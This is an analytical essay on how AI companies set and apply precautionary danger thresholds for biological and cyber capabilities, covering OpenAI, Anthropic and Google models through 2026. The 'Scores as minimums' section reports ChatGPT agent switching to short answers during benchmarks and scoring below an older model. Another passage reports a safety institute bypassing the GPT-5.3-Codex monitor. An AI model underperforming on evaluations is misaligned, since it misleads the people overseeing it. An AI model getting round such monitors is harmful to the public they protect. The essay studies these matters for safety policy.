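In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software tools, and treated it as "High" in biology. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. OpenAI applied the classification as a precaution because earlier models had been close to the threshold, and several small improvements could together carry a model across it.

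The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten questions that depend on searching the scientific literature and that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. A model with a 15% chance on each question would get at least four right only about 5% of the time, so the improvement was probably real, though choosing questions that o3 had failed may have exaggerated it. On a set of hard virology questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than o3. Seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 but found errors that could delay a semi-experienced user by months.

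Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing prompts that might help someone make a biological weapon and sending suspicious requests to experts for review. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. In *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objected that OpenAI's standard for securing High models is too vague for outsiders to check whether the company has met it.

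OpenAI made the same decision when it released GPT-5, again without definitive evidence. It has since treated other models as High in biology.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time. High means that a model removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI studied past attacks that did severe harm and found that all of them required skill in finding flaws, carrying out a complete attack and operating consistently. OpenAI tests each skill with one benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

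OpenAI regards passing all three benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it could conclude only that it was unable to rule High out. The benchmarks leave out defences that a real target would have. Irregular, a security company, also tested the model on multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless described it as the first model that "hits" High. His description blurred the difference between treating the model as High as a precaution and finding that it had reached that level.

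A rule that clears any model failing one of three benchmarks can miss hazards. If each benchmark independently identified 95% of High models, the rule would wrongly clear one in seven. Small differences can also decide the result. OpenAI had cleared the previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, because it lacked consistency, but it scored 87% on the consistency benchmark, compared with 90% for the new model. With 34 problems and three attempts at each, that is a difference of about three attempts. The improvement in complete attacks was larger, from 8 of 15 simulated networks to 12.

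OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored its use and redirected some risky traffic to a less capable model. It also withheld full API access, according to Fortune. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a general way to bypass the monitor. The method worked on 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 tries at each. This weakness reduces B, although OpenAI could still detect and ban accounts that used the method.

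### Mythos 5 and Astra

Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons, and a higher one for help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In June 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had passed the lower threshold but not the higher one. But *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* says that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic added protections against both kinds of weapon.

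Of these cases, this one is the closest to treating a patient after a negative test. The negative finding was also weak. Evaluators can test only separate steps towards a novel weapon, and they can conclude that the model is below the threshold because it cannot do a single step or because nobody has tested that step.

OpenAI next had to consider Critical, the level above High. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in well-secured systems on its own, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on them with little human guidance. In August 2026, a forthcoming model, Astra, performed well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out this level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, the company paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test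 environments and restricted network access. It also planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release.

According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity on 1 September and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. If OpenAI had waited for a firm conclusion before acting, work under the weaker controls could have continued for another three and a half weeks. By OpenAI's own assessment, the early precaution was therefore justified. This does not show that the earlier precautions were also necessary, since they concerned less capable models and, for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, a different hazard.

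### Scores as minimums

The tests of ChatGPT agent illustrate why OpenAI treats evaluation results as a lower bound on a model's ability. While SecureBio was running two of its benchmarks, the model stopped doing long chains of searches and began answering after a single short step, and its scores fell below those of o3, an older model. Anyone who took these scores at face value would have concluded that ChatGPT agent was less capable than o3.

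Under the policy, OpenAI also counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a model that declines to answer a dangerous question may still know the answer. GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 8.3% of one set of laboratory questions. If it had answered another 60% correctly, its score for this purpose would have been 68.3%.

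A lower bound does not show how much more the model can do, so someone still has to decide how large a margin to allow. Scores can also be too high. A model that browses the web may find the answers to test questions there, so OpenAI turned browsing off for some tests.

### Alert lines below the danger threshold

One way to allow a margin is to set an alert line below the score that would indicate danger, much like lowering the cut-off on a graded scan. The table uses the same invented group of 1,000 models, 100 of them hazardous, and assumes that the lower line raises the evaluation's sensitivity from 80% to 95% and reduces its specificity from 90% to 60%.

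| Safeguards added above | Hazardous models missed | Safe models flagged | Remaining risk after a pass | Total loss at a loss ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger line | 20 | 90 | 2.4% | 2,090 |
| Alert line | 5 | 360 | 0.9% | 860 |

The alert line misses 15 fewer hazardous models but flags 270 more safe ones, so it is better if the loss ratio is above 18. At a ratio of 100, adding safeguards to every model would result in a loss of 900 units, only slightly more than using the alert line. If the evaluation were slightly less sensitive, it would be better to add safeguards to every model without waiting for the result.

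*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which passed the company's early-warning line for help with cyberattacks. Google thought versions released in the next few months might reach the danger threshold, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

Google treated the alert as a reason to prepare. Preparing is less burdensome than restricting a model, and safeguards can take months to build, so a developer can reasonably start building them at a much lower probability of danger than it would require before applying them. Anthropic similarly began preparing ASL-3 safeguards after Claude Sonnet 3.7, although that model did not require them. In a system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI likewise judged the model below High in cybersecurity but expected its successors to reach that level soon.

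Nobody has a reliable way to set the margin between the two thresholds. Anthropic's original policy called for a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its methods could not confidently predict such a margin and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic (2026) used the phrase "zone of ambiguity" in February to explain why it was rewriting its policy. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

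The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act. Instead, it added safeguards because it was unsure whether one had been crossed, which left it with a weak case for asking others to do the same.

Different treatment thresholds can explain part of this, since a risk that justifies a filter may be too low to justify a costly industry-wide restriction. This explanation is weaker for cheap measures. If Anthropic could add filters at reasonable cost, rivals with similar models and costs should probably add them too, even though nobody has proved the models are dangerous. Some companies have added filters voluntarily.

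Besides uncertainty, Anthropic blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation. It also noted that one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections it had planned for more capable models. It cited a RAND report which found that defending model weights against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

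### Keeping safeguards but dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and to stop if it could not build them in time. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

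One reading is that minor and burdensome precautions need separate thresholds, as radiation and hormone drugs do for the prostate patient. The values below are invented.

| Measure | B | R | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and access checks | 80 | 1 | 1.2% | – |
| Pause | 100 | 30 | 23% | 59% |

At a 10% risk, the developer should add filters and continue. A pause would prevent less harm if rivals would soon release similar models anyway. With a B of 85, a pause would be better than filters only if the risk were above 85%. A company that cared only about the public could therefore still decline to pause because of its rivals.

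Anthropic may instead have changed the policy to avoid losing ground. Much of the 30 units lost in a pause might be revenue and market position, which matter more to the company than to everyone else. If the public would lose only 5 units, then with the original B of 100, a pause would be better for the public than filters if the risk exceeded 17%. At a risk of 40%, continuing would be better for the company, but a pause would be better for the public.

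Anthropic's published reasons fit both readings, and its commercial interest does not prove that they are insincere. However, a policy based on separate thresholds would be more convincing if it stated how likely a hazard must be before the company pauses. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that under the new policy it remained free to pause whenever it considered this appropriate, which leaves the costliest precaution largely to the judgement of the company that would pay for it.

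### Blocked legitimate work

Precautionary safeguards can block useful work, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques. OpenAI tested its monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex on deliberately difficult examples. The monitor caught 88.8% of the high-risk answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were high-risk. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more dangerous use, but acknowledged that they add to reviewers' work, which can delay the discovery of real attackers.

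These figures do not show how many legitimate users the monitor affects. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 answers in ordinary use are high-risk, and the monitor catches 89 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Only about 8% of its flags would be correct, but 99% of legitimate answers would get through.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the company may redirect legitimate security work to an older model, but that it expects this to affect a very small share of traffic. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a personal blog, cites dozens of programmers' complaints about false alarms. Such complaints show that false alarms happen, but not how often.

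The companies' main reply is to give trusted users more access. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme that lets security professionals verify their identity and continue high-risk defensive work. This reduces R without removing protection from everyone else, provided that vetting keeps attackers out. People who cannot easily prove they are legitimate, such as independent researchers, benefit least. OpenAI also accepts that some attackers may get through.

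### Discretion in place of fixed rules

A second objection is that companies can reinterpret their thresholds when they become inconvenient. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it said the wording of its framework was ambiguous and could be read as requiring safeguards for any internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model could also work independently for long periods. This clarification made the safeguards depend on an ability for which the company had no robust evaluation.

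Anthropic has also changed a threshold as its models approached it. In April 2026, it wrote that on a literal reading of its higher threshold, "many models already" provided significant help with novel weapons, but that this reading did not match the risk it was worried about. It revised the threshold on 26 May and two weeks later judged Mythos 5 to be below the new one. The timing does not show that the revision changed the result, and Anthropic added safeguards anyway. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient for the company.

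One argument for discretion is that a rule written before a hazard is well understood may fit the hazard badly. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than expected, and discretion allowed both companies to act before they had proof. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and requires outside experts to review them in some circumstances. Newman and colleagues want independent bodies to help set the thresholds too, as they do for food and medicines, with safety margins for uncertainty. A company could then be more cautious than the rules require but could not weaken them on its own.

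### Different thresholds at different companies

Companies also disagree about which hazards need a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both from April 2026. Evaluators had asked these and earlier models to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

| Model | Complete attacks | 95% confidence interval for the success rate |
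|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and applied the safeguards required for that rating. Mythos Preview triggered no cyber requirement under Anthropic's policy because the policy has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of the policy put off setting one, and version 3.0 dropped the cyber category. Mythos Preview may still have had cyber safeguards, since Anthropic could choose to restrict the model without a threshold.

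The results show that both models could sometimes complete the attack, which raises the question of why only one company had a rule for it. Ten attempts per model are too few to establish that Mythos Preview was the better attacker. If the two models were equally capable, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that would require stronger safeguards for any model that completes the attack at a fixed computing budget. This would be easier to check than a company's own judgement, but ten attempts would miss many hazards. A model that succeeded 5% of the time would fail all ten in 60% of evaluations. The rule would also not have applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had already treated as High in February. A common minimum would therefore need to leave companies free to act earlier, as the proposal does.

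Shared rules could also reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. According to A News, on 30 November it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems. If rivals had to stop at the same point, each company would lose less ground by pausing and would need less reason to do so.

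The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested setting it partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity does not measure danger directly, so developers would still have to find the perplexity at which monitoring begins to miss too much.
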